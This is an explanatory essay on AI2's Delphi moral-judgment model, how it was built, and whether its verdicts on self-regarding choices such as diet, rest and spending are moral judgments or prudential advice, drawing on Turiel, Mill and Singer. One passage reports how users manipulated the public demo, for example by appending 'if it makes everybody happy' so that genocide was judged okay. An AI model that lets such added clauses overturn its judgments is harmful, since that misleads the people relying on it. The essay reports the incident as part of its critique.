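# Delphi's moral judgments about eating, resting, gambling and other self-regarding choices

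## What Delphi was and how it answered questions

Delphi was an AI model that gave a short moral verdict on any situation a person typed into it. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a research institute in Seattle, released it in October 2021 along with a paper, *Delphi* (2021). In one example from the paper, a person with a soy allergy drinks soy milk. Delphi put the act in its negative class and added "It's bad."

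Delphi gave the same verdict, "it's bad," on having a drink one is allergic to and on helping a friend spread fake news. An allergic reaction can be serious, and a friend might advise against the drink, but that would be health advice, and AI2's researchers had built Delphi to predict moral judgments. The person most likely to suffer is the drinker, who has not obviously wronged anyone, while spreading fake news deceives other people. Readers cannot tell from Delphi's wording that one is a health risk and the other a moral failing.

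Delphi had picked up something about which drinks suit which people, so ignorance about food does not explain its output in the allergy case. According to GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*, it judged soy milk "okay" for a lactose-intolerant drinker. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the later journal version of the work by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, includes the allergy input in a figure of representative predictions, presented as evidence that Delphi adjusts its verdicts to context. By that standard the 2021 output looks like a success, since the allergy counts against the drink, but it is odd that Delphi gave a moral verdict at all.

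Self-regarding conduct, such as eating badly, sleeping late or betting one's own money, mainly affects the person who does it. Hardly anything people do affects only themselves, since even a gambler betting his own money may have children to feed. Judgments about such conduct are often prudential, meaning that they concern what is good or bad for the person acting, whereas moral judgments concern whether the conduct is right or wrong.

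Descriptive ethics is the study of what people believe to be right or wrong, as opposed to what is right or wrong. *Can machines learn morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), the July 2022 revision of the first paper, calls "people think abandoning babies is bad" descriptive and "abandoning babies is bad" prescriptive. It places Delphi on the descriptive side, so "It's bad" about the soy milk would be shorthand for a prediction that people think it is bad. This leaves open whether people think it *morally* bad or just a stupid thing to do.

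### How AI2 built the model

Delphi began as T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. T5, short for "Text-To-Text Transfer Transformer," handles every task by taking in one piece of text and generating another. Delphi therefore generated its verdicts as text rather than looking them up in a table of rules.

Jiang and colleagues started Delphi's moral training from Unicorn, a version of T5-11B. Researchers had already tuned Unicorn on Rainbow, a collection of common-sense question sets about everyday physical and social situations. The team chose Unicorn because moral judgments often depend on facts about how the world works. They give the example of asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, which nobody can judge without knowing what a live wire does. The soy milk case also depends on such facts. The extra step made little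 difference, though. Training directly from T5-11B lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, probably because plain T5 had already learned most of the relevant knowledge.

Delphi's moral training used the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments from five existing datasets, whose labels came from crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks). Four passes through the data took about 72 hours on Google's specialized chips.

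No one gave the model a principle. Jiang and colleagues defend this "bottom-up" approach in the 2022 revision on two grounds. First, AI systems of the time could not reliably apply abstract rules to messy cases, especially where rules conflict. Second, people have not agreed on the general principles of morality, so scientists who picked some would be imposing their own. They compare their method to one the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, which puts many particular cases to many people and then looks for patterns in their answers.

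This decision had a less obvious drawback for private choices. Many people hold that adults may do as they like with their own bodies and money so long as they hurt nobody else. A designer working from principles could have built that principle into the system, but it could affect Delphi's answers only to the extent that the crowdworkers' judgments happened to reflect it.

### Three kinds of question

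Delphi's training covered three forms of input. The most common, making up about 70% of the Norm Bank, was the free-form mode, in which a user describes or asks about a situation and the model gives a judgment. For "driving your friend to the airport without bringing your license," the output was "it is irresponsible." Users could add circumstances with "if" or "when," which often changed the judgment. Ignoring a friend's phone call was "rude," but ignoring a call from a friend after a fight was "ok." The researchers also gave the model the same action in several grammatical forms ("eating pizza," "ate pizza," "eat pizza") so that its judgments would depend less on wording.

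In the yes/no mode, the input states an opinion, and Delphi predicts whether society at large would agree with it. Given "women cannot be scientists," Delphi returned "no, women can." Much of the training data for this mode came from rules of thumb, one-sentence norms written by crowdworkers. The researchers semi-automatically reversed the meaning of these norms. For example, they changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and paired the new sentence with the answer "no, it is kind."

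The third mode compared two situations, such as mowing the lawn at noon and mowing it at 3am, and marked one as more acceptable. Fewer than 2% of the Norm Bank's examples had this form. By 2022, Jiang and colleagues had moved their description of it to an appendix and noted that comparison was not Delphi's intended use.

Delphi gave its soy milk verdict in the free-form mode, where the user uses no moral vocabulary, so the word "bad" came entirely from Delphi. That makes the verdict more interesting than a yes/no answer would have been. Someone who enters "it's wrong to drink soy milk with a soy allergy" has already framed the matter as a question of wrongness, and Delphi can only agree or disagree.

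### A class and a phrase

The model generates a free-form answer as one string, with tags separating its two parts. The first part is the class, which is 1 for good, 0 for discretionary (up to the individual) and −1 for bad. The second part is the open-text judgment, a short phrase. Jiang and colleagues distinguish phrases that attribute a quality to the act ("it's rude") from those about permission ("you are not allowed to") and those about obligation ("you should").

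The phrase can express distinctions that the numerical class cannot. Delphi's answer was "OK" for throwing a ball, "dangerous" for throwing a metal ball, and "rude" for throwing a meatball, which separates a question of safety from one of manners. The class has no value for "unwise" or "unsafe," so a warning about someone's health doesn't quite fit anywhere. It can go under discretionary, which treats the risk as the person's own business, or under bad, which groups it with cruelty and fraud.

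Delphi gave the soy milk a class of −1 and the phrase "It's bad," which didn't soften the judgment because it is about as unspecific as the number. GeekWire reports that Delphi called mixing bleach with ammonia "dangerous." If Delphi had used that word for the soy milk, most people would have read it as a safety warning and thought no more about it.

Delphi did not treat all eating as a moral matter. Jiang and colleagues mention that it classed "eating apples" as discretionary, and they comment that eating apples is good but has no strong moral implications.

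The class and the phrase in an answer could also conflict, and *Delphi* includes examples. Press reports tended to quote only the phrase, so anyone using them to collect the model's verdicts can't tell from a quoted "you shouldn't" whether the model classed the act as bad or left it to the individual.

### Papers, demo and disclaimers

AI2 released the paper and a public website, Ask Delphi, on October 14, 2021. (AI2's December newsletter (2021) dates the demo to November, but GeekWire and the research paper *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) both give October 14.) The researchers had meant the site mainly for other AI researchers, but it went viral and received 3 million unique queries within a few weeks.

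Many users tried to break Delphi, and they quickly succeeded. They found that adding "if it makes everybody happy" to the question of whether genocide is okay changed Delphi's answer from wrong to okay. Others got racist and sexist verdicts from it. The researchers responded by filtering the output and posting a series of notices about what the site was for.

The wording of those notices changed over time. An October 2021 article in The Verge, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, quoted a disclaimer saying that the demo was "intended to study the promises and limitations of machine ethics." Terms and conditions were added later. The version 1.0.4 notice, quoted in Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, put more weight on the limitations and referred to modeling people's moral judgments instead of "machine ethics." It spoke of "the promises and more importantly, the limitations"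 of such modeling. In a blog post, the researchers conceded mistakes and said they were surprised by how adversarial the public had been. Eventually, visitors had to pass an entry screen to reach the model. Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines with Colin Allen* describes three boxes on that screen, which users had to tick to confirm that they understood the terms and knew that offensive output might appear.

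The revised paper of July 2022 reported over four million queries, which suggests that most of the traffic had come in the first weeks. By then the site was running Delphi+, a version retrained partly on queries from the public. Filters had also been added since October 2021, so a screenshot of a verdict from that month is weak evidence of how the site would have answered the same question in the summer of 2022, and vice versa. The soy milk output appeared in the first paper, so it came from the original Delphi.

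The researchers also changed how they described Delphi. The 2021 abstract opens with the question of what it would take "to teach a machine to behave ethically." The 2022 abstract presents a system for reasoning about "descriptive ethical judgments," and in the paper they warn against using Delphi as a moral authority or a source of ethical advice. The journal version, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* accepted in December 2024 and published in 2025, describes a system that predicts "the moral judgements of US participants." It also adds an experimental system that combines Delphi with explicit moral rules.

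In 2022 Jiang and colleagues reported as their headline result that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time on unseen examples from the Norm Bank. The journal version gives the same figure but describes it as the share of predictions that match the crowdworkers' labels. The second description is better. A match on the soy milk case would show that Delphi had anticipated a crowdworker's label, but it would be strange to call that correct if the crowdworker had only meant that the drink was bad for you.

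The public demo may no longer work. AI2's undated *Featured Demos* list includes Delphi as a research prototype, but npm's *delphi-ai*, an unofficial package that sent queries to the demo's server and returned the replies, is now marked "permanently broken." AI2 may have shut the server down, or only changed how it accepts requests. The journal version points to public copies of the code and models, and researchers can request the Norm Bank through a form, so it should be possible to ask Delphi the soy milk question again without the website.

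## What Delphi said about eating, resting, gambling and other private choices

Few of Delphi's verdicts on private choices survive in a form readers can check. The most reliable are the ones the researchers published themselves. *Delphi*, the October 2021 paper, contains long tables of inputs and the model's answers, and Jiang and colleagues reprinted most of those rows in 2022.

Journalists and academics who tried the website quoted other answers, but most of these lack a class or version number, which makes them harder to use. The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit to offer* (2021), Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022) and the Carnegie Council essay each include a couple of answers about harmless private acts.

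The 2021 paper also includes judgments about smoking and shopping that are labels from the Commonsense Norm Bank dataset, not Delphi's answers. The researchers printed them because they had used them as sample answers for GPT-3, the OpenAI language model they were comparing with Delphi. Delphi may or may not have given the same judgments.

In the table, a class of −1 means bad and 0 means discretionary. "Not given" means that the source has only the phrase.

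| Input | Class | Open-text judgment | Version | Source and grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking milk if I'm lactose intolerant. | −1 | It's bad | Original, 2021 | *Delphi*, published output |
| Drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy. | −1 | It's bad | Original, 2021 | *Delphi*, published output |
| Drinking coffee if you're pregnant. | −1 | You shouldn't | Original, 2021 | *Delphi*, published output |
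| Drinking coffee if you're a Mormon. | −1 | You shouldn't | Original, 2021 | *Delphi*, published output |
| Eating meat that is expired by one week / by three days | None (comparison) | One week is more acceptable | Original, 2021 | *Delphi*, published output |
| Feeding your kid cheeseburger. | 0 | It's okay | Original, 2021 | *Delphi*, published output |
| Skipping work because you feel lazy. | −1 | It's bad | Original, 2021 | *Delphi*, published output |
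| Skipping an optional work because you feel lazy. | 0 | It's okay | Original, 2021 | *Delphi*, published output |
| You shouldn't use PTO every week. | Not given | Yes, you shouldn't | Original, 2021 | *Delphi*, published output |
| You shouldn't do things that make you cry. | Not given | Yes, you shouldn't | Original, 2021 | *Delphi*, published output |
| Is going out and have fun every once in a while a bad behavior? | Not given | It's good | Original, 2021 | *Delphi*, published output |
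| It is ok to go to the pizza shop alone. | Not given | Yes, it is ok | Original, 2021 | *Delphi*, published output |
| Mowing the lawn when there's no grass. | −1 | You shouldn't | Original, 2021 | *Delphi*, published output |
| "Making pancakes," with "without apologizing" added | Not given | Rude (paraphrase) | Public demo, October 2021 | The Verge, reported output |
| Getting a fecal transplant | Not given | It's disgusting | Not stated | Nautilus, reported output |
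| Spending $15 billion on Christmas presents for one's own children (paraphrase) | Not given | It's wasteful | Not stated | Carnegie Council, reported output |
| given getting mad at my gf for smoking some cigs, smoking cigarettes. | Not given | It's bad | None (training data) | *Delphi*, dataset label |
| is purchasing the most expensive thing in the store ok from a moral perspective | Not given | It's bad | None (training data) | *Delphi*, dataset label |
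| … wasting time on things that aren't important. | Not given | It's bad | None (training data) | *Delphi*, dataset label |

The two papers and three articles contain no Delphi output on gambling, staying in bed, a person's own smoking, getting drunk at home or an adult eating junk food. Users shared many of Delphi's answers on social media, so verdicts on these subjects may well exist.

### Food and drink

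Delphi classed drinking milk as discretionary, but changed this to bad when the researchers added that the drinker was lactose intolerant. It gave the same answer, −1 and "It's bad," in a case involving a soy allergy. The answer doesn't reflect how serious the risk is, since a glass of milk causes most lactose-intolerant people only discomfort, whereas a soy allergy can put someone in hospital.

Delphi also gave matching verdicts on drinking coffee while pregnant and drinking coffee as a Mormon, although the objections behind them have little in common. Drinking coffee while pregnant may affect the unborn child, so it is not purely self-regarding. The Mormon case presumably reflects a religious prohibition, as Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) point out in their critique of Delphi, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. Delphi returned "It's okay" when the coffee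 drinker was a Democrat.

Delphi said "It's wrong" for a vegan to drink milk, a harsher phrase than it used for the person with the allergy. A vegan might not consider this a private choice, because of how dairy cows are treated. Delphi also called it "hypocritical" for an atheist to go to a Catholic church. The Mormon, the vegan and the atheist all depart from a rule or belief of their own group, and Delphi judged them by it. Many outsiders would say that drinking coffee is a Mormon's private choice.

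Delphi ranked meat a week past its date as more acceptable than meat three days past it, which is probably just a mistake. The order is backwards as health advice and makes no more sense as morality. This result came from the comparison mode, where Delphi picked the right action only 77.8% of the time on the validation data, compared with 51.8% for always giving the more common answer. The ranking also doesn't imply that either action is wrong.

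Delphi's closest outputs on junk food are mostly lenient. It judged it acceptable for parents to feed a child a cheeseburger and for someone to go to the pizza shop alone, though it called feeding a cheeseburger to a cat "wrong." One of the printed training examples, about a boy who asks his father for cookies instead of crackers, is labeled "It's good." These examples don't show how Delphi would judge an adult who lives on burgers, but they don't suggest that it disapproved of unhealthy food in general.

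### Work, rest and spare time

Delphi judged skipping work out of laziness to be bad, but skipping optional work for the same reason to be okay. Failing to turn up for work burdens an employer and some coworkers, so the first verdict concerns other people. If laziness itself were the problem, Delphi should have judged both to be bad.

Delphi's judgments of missing work also depended on the reason. It labeled skipping work to visit a museum "irresponsible" and skipping it to visit the hospital "understandable." It excused a sick worker whose boss disapproved.

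Delphi's answer about paid time off (PTO) was stranger. Given the statement "You shouldn't use PTO every week," it answered, "Yes, you shouldn't." An employer might struggle to cover for someone who is away every week, but the leave is part of the worker's pay. Delphi also agreed that people shouldn't do things that make them cry, which taken literally would rule out watching sad films and chopping onions. In both cases Delphi only had to agree or disagree with a statement that already contained "shouldn't", so these answers are weaker evidence of strictness than the soy milk verdict.

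Delphi generally approved of rest and fun. It judged going out now and then "good" and needing time away from one's family "okay," and it rejected the statements that it is wrong to want your own space sometimes and wrong to want an economical car. GPT-3, after seeing thirty examples from the training data, gave the disapproving answer in all four cases. It also answered no to the pizza shop example. On paid leave, GPT-3 was more permissive than Delphi, with the garbled reply "Yes, you should." Training on the full Norm Bank may have made Delphi less likely to condemn harmless choices than a general-purpose model of the time. But the researchers picked these examples for a paper about Delphi's advantages, so the difference could be smaller in general.

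Nobody seems to have published a Delphi verdict on staying in bed. The closest evidence about rest comes from a test for social bias in the 2021 paper, which paired 200 social groups with 44 actions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, including "taking time to rest" and "taking a vacation." Delphi gave the expected answer on all the actions for every gender identity and sexual orientation tested, so it accepted that women, men or gay people may rest. In 2022 the researchers changed the wording to a "right to rest and leisure," which is a different question because someone can have a right to rest and still be lazy to use it at a particular time.

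The training labels on rest are mild as well. One label is agreement with the statement that you should stay at home after surgery. In another, going to bed earlier than a roommate is labeled more acceptable than being dishonest with one's parents about university.

### Money, smoking, alcohol and gambling

Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, the philosophers who wrote the Carnegie Council essay, asked Delphi about spending different amounts on Christmas presents for one's own children. Delphi said $15 was "reasonable," $15,000 and $15 million were okay, and $15 billion was "wasteful." The children benefit, so this isn't purely spending on oneself, but the example doesn't suggest that Delphi judged extravagance harshly. Allen and Karlan took it as a sign that Delphi's opinions favored the rich.

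The training label for buying the most expensive thing in the store is "It's bad." Quoting that label as Delphi's opinion would give nearly the opposite impression from the Christmas answers. A single label can also be plain wrong, as in the same list of thirty, where being grateful for a gift is marked as bad.

Two more examples about treats in the 2021 paper could cause the same confusion. One claims that someone deserves a spa day because friends took one, and the other that a new color justifies buying a new phone. Both are labeled −1 and come from a part of the ETHICS dataset that the researchers left out of the Norm Bank. In that part, −1 means that the reason given is a poor one.

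The printed evidence on smoking is again a label from a human judge. The situation described a man's anger at his girlfriend for smoking, so the judge had a quarrel to consider as well as a health risk. The closest output ranked asking one's husband if he wants ice as more acceptable than asking if he wants a cigarette, but that concerns an offer to someone else.

The examples involving alcohol concern only its consequences. Delphi ranked being late to class because of a hangover below being late because of bad weather. It answered "You shouldn't" to driving a friend to the airport the morning after getting drunk, a choice that also affects the friend and other road users. Neither answer shows how Delphi would have judged the drinking itself.

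With gambling there isn't even a near miss. None of the printed outputs or labels involves a bet of one's own money.

### Odd and pointless behavior

In practice, Delphi's bad class (−1) included some conduct that harms nobody and isn't especially risky, but that people merely find strange. Delphi gave −1 and "You shouldn't" to mowing a lawn that has no grass, which wastes the person's own time. It also gave −1, with the phrase "It's unusual," to young people living in assisted living facilities, although a young person with a disability may have every reason to live in one.

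Jim Davies, a cognitive scientist who tried Delphi for Nautilus, entered a fecal transplant, which can treat disease effectively, and Delphi answered, "It's disgusting." He then entered "Do something disgusting," and Delphi answered, "It's wrong." Together, the two answers imply that a legitimate treatment is wrong, but Delphi did not draw that conclusion, and Davies quotes no class for the transplant. He also found that Delphi called "becoming a robot" "bad" and "becoming a cyborg" "acceptable," with no obvious principle behind the difference.

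Dawson (2021) reports in the press article *An ‘ethical’ AI trained on human morals has turned racist* that Delphi judged "Casually masturbating with friends?" to be wrong. Even if the friends all agree, the act involves other people, so it is not self-regarding.

### How added details changed the verdict

Many of the published outputs come in families, with one basic act and a series of added circumstances. Milk is the clearest case:

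- Drinking milk was okay.
- It became bad when the drinker was lactose intolerant.
- It was okay again when the lactose-intolerant drinker had gone days without access to water.

The last reversal is sensible, since thirst is a much bigger problem than a stomach ache. Similarly, Delphi called cleaning a toilet bowl with a shirt "unsanitary" but judged it acceptable if you had nothing else to use.

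The bleach examples are less reassuring. Delphi labeled mixing bleach with ammonia "dangerous" but doing it for an experiment "okay," although the fumes are no safer in an experiment, for the person mixing or for anyone else in the building. The label changed back to "dangerous" when the experimenter had no goggles, as though eye protection were the main concern.

One pair of verdicts matches the distinction between harming oneself and harming others. Delphi found it "understandable" to decline a vaccine for a noncontagious disease, and ranked this as more acceptable than declining one for a contagious disease. The researchers present the pair as a comparison of personal liberty with social responsibility. The pair is consistent with the view that private risks are people's own business, but many other explanations would also fit it, and the soy milk verdict conflicts with that view.

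The Verge found that Delphi would call "standing still" or "making pancakes" rude once the user added "without apologizing," even though the phrase had no bearing on the act. A user could get almost any innocent activity condemned this way. People mostly write "without apologizing" after describing some offense, and Delphi apparently treated the phrase as a sign of one.

Other changes had no visible cause. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues reported that Delphi rated practicing drums "okay" at 12:00pm and 12:15pm but "rude" at 12:30pm. Drumming isn't a purely private choice, since neighbors can hear it, but the same inconsistency would be just as much of a problem in one. They also tested Delphi on 259 actions with contexts they wrote by hand. By their own standard, it got about one in nine wrong, an accuracy of 88.7% against 75.4% for GPT-3's better result.

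Delphi's wording also changed between the two papers. Its answer on skipping work out of laziness went from "It's bad" in 2021 to "It's wrong" in 2022, which sounds more like a moral charge. But the class stayed at −1, as it did for every other condemned item in the groups about drinks, work and bleach, so the new wording in this one answer may not reflect a different judgment.

### Why the examples cannot give a rate

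We can't calculate how often Delphi condemned private choices, because no count is available of all the ones people asked about, including those it didn't object to. Jiang and colleagues sorted some of the public's queries by whether they mentioned gender, race or another identity, but that doesn't identify the queries about diet or sleep.

The users who posted answers were mostly looking for silly ones. Allen and Karlan describe a favorite from version 1.0, in which Delphi said it was immoral to mash potatoes violently to feed one's children. Version 1.0.4 no longer gave that answer. Sensible answers rarely got the same attention. In a short blog post, *Ask Delphi*, Downes (2021) tried a number of examples and found the results "generally good," with some poor responses to trickier questions, but didn't record any of them, so a collection of screenshots would include the potato answer but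 none of the answers Downes saw.

The researchers were selective in a different way, writing many of their inputs to show that Delphi could follow a change of context and others to show where it failed. Critics then drew on the same tables. Talat and colleagues took the soy milk and coffee verdicts they discuss from the 2021 paper, so their discussion does not independently confirm those results.

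Even a proper percentage of private choices that Delphi condemned would need a baseline. A model that never answered "bad" would have been right 66.1% of the time on the free-form mode's validation data, so about a third of the labels across all subjects were "bad". If Delphi had condemned a third of private choices, that would only have matched the overall rate of "bad" labels.

The researchers built their harder test set partly from questions that people had typed into an early version of the demo. The set is no better for finding a natural rate, though, because the researchers sampled its 2,160 examples to match the mix of good, discretionary and bad in the ordinary test data.

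The 2021 paper includes three small random samples of the training data, each a list of thirty examples that the researchers used to prompt GPT-3 in one of the three modes. The free-form list is the most useful here because it gives verdicts on acts, while the other two give agreement with statements and rankings of pairs. Three of the free-form examples, or 10%, condemn largely self-regarding conduct: the smoking, the expensive purchase and the wasted time. With so few examples, the true share of the free-form training data could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. These figures describe the training labels, and Delphi's own answers may have differed.

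Measuring how often Delphi itself judges private acts to be wrong would require drawing up a list of them in advance, putting them all to one version of the model and counting the −1s. Each act would need several wordings, because a difference of a quarter of an hour in the wording changed the verdict on drum practice. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* probed Delphi systematically, but to find out whether it had learned any consistent ethical principles.

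## When "you shouldn't" is a moral judgment and when it is advice

Even a full count of Delphi's −1 verdicts on private acts would not show whether those verdicts were moral judgments or advice. Someone who tells a pregnant friend "you shouldn't drink coffee" may be criticizing her or just passing on what a doctor said. Delphi used the same words, so critics who accuse it of moralizing need a reason to read them as criticism.

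### The objection that Delphi mixed several kinds of judgment

Talat and colleagues argue that Delphi's makers put several kinds of judgment under one heading. Their argument takes only a paragraph, and it has four steps:

1. Delphi's makers present it as a model of descriptive morality, so its verdicts should concern what people think is right or wrong.
2. Several published verdicts concern something else. The soy milk verdict is about health, the one on Mormons and coffee is about a religious rule, and "indefensible," for cleaning a toilet bowl with a national flag, is about politics.
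3. A judgment about health, religion or politics is not necessarily a moral judgment. Drinking soy milk with an allergy may be unhealthy, but it isn't unethical.
4. Delphi's makers have therefore counted as moral a number of judgments that may not be.

The conclusion is modest, and it follows if the steps before it are true. There is less evidence about how common the problem was. Talat and colleagues write that the data used to train or test Delphi "frequently" contain judgments of other kinds, but their only examples are four of Delphi's outputs. A model can produce a strange output from sensible labels, so these examples don't show that any crowdworker thought of soy milk as a moral issue.

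The flag is also a poor example of a non-moral matter. *Affect, Culture, and Morality* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993), a psychology study, asked people in Brazil and the United States about almost the same act, in which a woman cuts up her old flag and cleans the bathroom with it. Better-off participants mostly found such acts offensive but not morally wrong, while poorer participants more often condemned them. A model of what people believe therefore can't leave out the flag just because its critics consider flags a political matter.

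The coffee example is stronger, partly because Delphi's researchers had marked "You shouldn't" as approximately correct for coffee in pregnancy. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) point this out in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, an earlier version of the critique, and object that the researchers list no medical training and that doctors disagree about the risks. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists recommends moderate consumption, so a flat "you shouldn't" is too strict as medical advice. It may well be right as a prediction of what people would say. To be a moral judgment, it would also need some claim about what a pregnant woman owes the child. Whether the answer is correct depends on which of these it was supposed to be, and the researchers' mark doesn't show which they meant.

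### What "should" refers to

Talat and colleagues, drawing on the linguist Angelika Kratzer, also argue that the meaning of a word like "should" depends on a background that speakers usually leave unstated. Their example is the question "should I do my homework?" The answer can depend on what the student wants (the bouletic reading), what the student is trying to achieve (the teleological reading), or what the rules require (the deontic reading). For a student who would rather be outside but needs to pass the course and attends a school with compulsory homework, the answers are no, yes and yes.

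Kratzer's theory explains how "should" can express both moral judgments and advice. In simplified form, we take the situations that are possible given the facts and rank them by some standard. "You should do it" is true if you do it in all the top-ranked situations. The word "should" indicates only that there is a ranking, and we get the standard from the context.

For the person with the soy allergy, "you shouldn't drink the soy milk" is true if the standard is staying healthy, because in the best situations by that standard the person doesn't drink it. If the standard is enjoying the taste, the sentence may be false. If the standard is treating other people properly, the sentence is false when neither choice is better than the other, which is normally the case.

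A reader can often guess from the subject whether "you shouldn't" is a moral judgment or advice. Jiang and colleagues (2021) reported that Delphi answered "You shouldn't" when asked whether it is bad to get too close to a skunk, and nobody would take that as an accusation. The guess is harder when the subject is coffee or paid leave, and on a website about machine ethics, the obvious guess is that the judgment is moral.

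Talat and colleagues hold that only the deontic reading, the one about rules, could raise an ethical question. This is slightly too simple. Many rules, including the rules of chess and most dress codes, have nothing to do with ethics. And for utilitarians, the moral "should" is itself about reaching a goal, because they believe the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Kratzer's theory shows that "you shouldn't" is ambiguous, but we can't use it to determine which uses of the phrase are moral.

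Delphi's actual phrase for the soy milk was "It's bad," which is ambiguous in much the same way as "you shouldn't." Something can be bad *for* you or bad *of* you, and without the preposition users couldn't tell which sense applied. Soy milk is bad for someone with the allergy. It would be bad of them to drink it only if there were some further reason, such as a promise to a worried parent or a friend who would have to drive them to the hospital.

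### How psychologists tell the kinds apart

People seem to make these distinctions from an early age. Elliot Turiel argued, most fully in *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983), that children distinguish moral rules from conventions. They treat hitting as wrong even where no rule forbids it, but they think calling a teacher by her first name would be fine if the school allowed it. Larry Nucci added a category of personal matters. For *Conceptions of Personal Issues* (1981), he had children and young adults rank acts by how wrong they were and pick out those that should be a person's own business. They ranked moral offenses as the most wrong, then breaches of convention, then personal choices, which they mostly thought were nobody else's concern.

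Together with prudential judgments, this gives four kinds:

| Kind | What it concerns | How people tend to judge it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Harm, fairness and rights between people | Wrong even without a rule | Hitting another child |
| Conventional | Customs that a group shares | Fine if the group changes the rule | Calling a teacher by her first name |
| Prudential | Harm to the person acting | Unwise, with or without a rule | Running on ice |
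| Personal | Taste and private life | The person's own business | Choosing a hairstyle |

The distinction between moral and prudential rules matters most for Delphi. Children drew it in Marie Tisak and Turiel's *Children's Conceptions of Moral and Prudential Rules* (1984), though it seems hard for a child to draw because breaking either kind of rule can get someone hurt. Tisak and Turiel asked children of about six to ten how wrong it would be to break rules against harming others and rules against endangering oneself, and why. The children saw the point of both kinds, since both prevent injuries, but they thought breaking the moral rules was worse because of how people should treat each other. They explained the prudential rules by what would happen to the child who broke them.

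If primary school children can tell moral judgments from prudential advice, it is fair to complain that Delphi's class labels could not mark the difference. The soy milk and the skunk would both be prudential matters on Turiel's scheme, while coffee in pregnancy would be partly moral.

The research can't prove that harming yourself is *never* a moral matter, though. Turiel and his colleagues define morality in terms of how people treat each other, so their definition excludes harming yourself. Their interviews show that people judge harming yourself differently from harming others, but someone could accept that and still think harming yourself is a milder moral wrong. The flag study also suggests that some groups treat a much wider range of conduct as a moral matter than others do.

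### Mill on folly and wrongdoing

John Stuart Mill gave a well-known defense of the narrow view in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that self-regarding faults, such as rashness, obstinacy, living beyond one's means and being unable to resist harmful pleasures, "are not properly immoralities," however far someone takes them. They may show foolishness or a lack of self-respect, but they deserve moral blame only when the person also breaks a duty to somebody else. Mill did consider cruelty, envy and dishonesty moral vices.

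Mill still wanted people to point out each other's faults, and he regretted that politeness stopped them. He considered the self-regarding virtues almost as important as the social ones, and perhaps equally important. In his view, we may advise a foolish man even when he hasn't asked, think less of him, and avoid his company. But we shouldn't set out to punish him, since he already suffers from his mistake, and we should feel pity or dislike rather than resentment. Mill would not have objected to a friend calling the soy milk a stupid idea. Because Delphi had no such feelings, its users had to guess whether they had received a warning or a reproach.

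Mill anticipates the objection that nobody lives in isolation. A man who ruins his health or his finances hurts the people who depend on him, leaves the community worse off and sets a bad example. Mill's imagined opponent lists gambling, drunkenness, idleness and uncleanliness, and asks why the law and public opinion shouldn't suppress them. Mill admits that such conduct can do real harm to others. He treats it as a moral matter when it breaks "a distinct and assignable obligation" to particular people, or creates a definite risk of damage. Where the harm to society is vague and indirect, he thinks society can bear it for the sake of freedom. He answers the worry about bad example by saying that anyone who sees the misconduct will usually see its painful results too.

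This argument works better as one about interference than as one about morality. We could agree that nobody should punish a man for drinking himself senseless at home and still think he acts wrongly. Mill denies that we are accountable to others for such things because holding people accountable would not be good for mankind. To conclude from this that the man's drinking isn't immoral, we would also have to accept, as Mill apparently did, that an act is immoral only if other people may properly hold us to account for it.

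Mill also argued that the majority is usually right about duties to others, because people only have to judge how some kind of conduct would affect themselves. He thought the majority was just as likely to be wrong as right about self-regarding conduct, because public opinion on such matters is at best "some people's opinion of what is good or bad for other people." If Mill was right, pooling the judgments of thousands of crowdworkers, as Delphi did, should work reasonably well for theft and betrayal and much worse for diet and sleep.

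Jiang and colleagues can reply that they were only predicting opinion, right or wrong. But in 2022 they suggested that, if there are moral truths, pooling many people's judgments may bring us closer to them, much as averaging many guesses gives a good estimate of how many marbles are in a jar. Averaging only helps if the guesses don't all lean the same way. Mill gives a reason to expect that judgments about private matters will lean the same way, since people tend to consult their own tastes.

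### Whether anyone can owe a duty to themselves

The philosopher Marcus Singer argued in 1959 that the whole idea of a duty to oneself makes no sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* gives his argument as three premises:

- If one person has a duty to another, the other has a right against them.
- Anyone who has a right against someone can give it up and so release that person from the duty.
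- Nobody can release themselves from a duty.

Singer concluded that there are no duties to oneself. If you owe a friend $5, the friend can tell you to forget it. If you owed yourself $5, you could cancel the debt whenever you didn't feel like paying, so it wouldn't bind you.

People do talk as though they had duties to themselves. Singer argued that "you owe it to yourself to take a vacation" is an emphatic way of telling someone that they have every right to take one and would be foolish not to. On this account, people often use moral words to give practical advice. If crowdworkers talk this way too, a moral-sounding verdict about soy milk need not express a moral belief.

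The argument has a large gap as a defense of Mill's view, because it only covers duties that people owe *to* themselves. A parent may owe it to her children to stay healthy, and some philosophers believe in duties that we don't owe to anyone in particular. Daniel Kading, an early critic of Singer, argued that we are morally obligated to maximize goodness even when the only result is our own happiness. Someone who agrees with Kading can consistently say that drinking the soy milk is wrong because it makes the world slightly worse.

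Other critics reject Singer's conclusion itself. Anita Allen asks why we should treat talk of duties to oneself as a figure of speech when people seem to mean it. Many people's intuitions also go against Singer in some cases, such as when someone risks terrible injuries for a trivial thrill or accepts humiliation to fit in. It seems possible to think that these people do something wrong even if they hurt nobody else. But intuitions about terrible injuries may not apply to smaller harms, such as an upset stomach.

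Two recent replies take the problem of release more seriously. Paul Schofield argues that you can't always release yourself, because the person with the complaint may be you at a later time. A young smoker can decide that the risk is worth it, but in Schofield's view the same person, ill with lung cancer decades later, could justifiably demand that their younger self had smoked less. The young smoker doesn't yet have that later perspective, so can't waive the demand. Critics object that this would also forbid harmless trade-offs. It seems fine to take a drug that cures a serious illness now and causes unpleasant side effects next year, even though the later self gets only the side effects.

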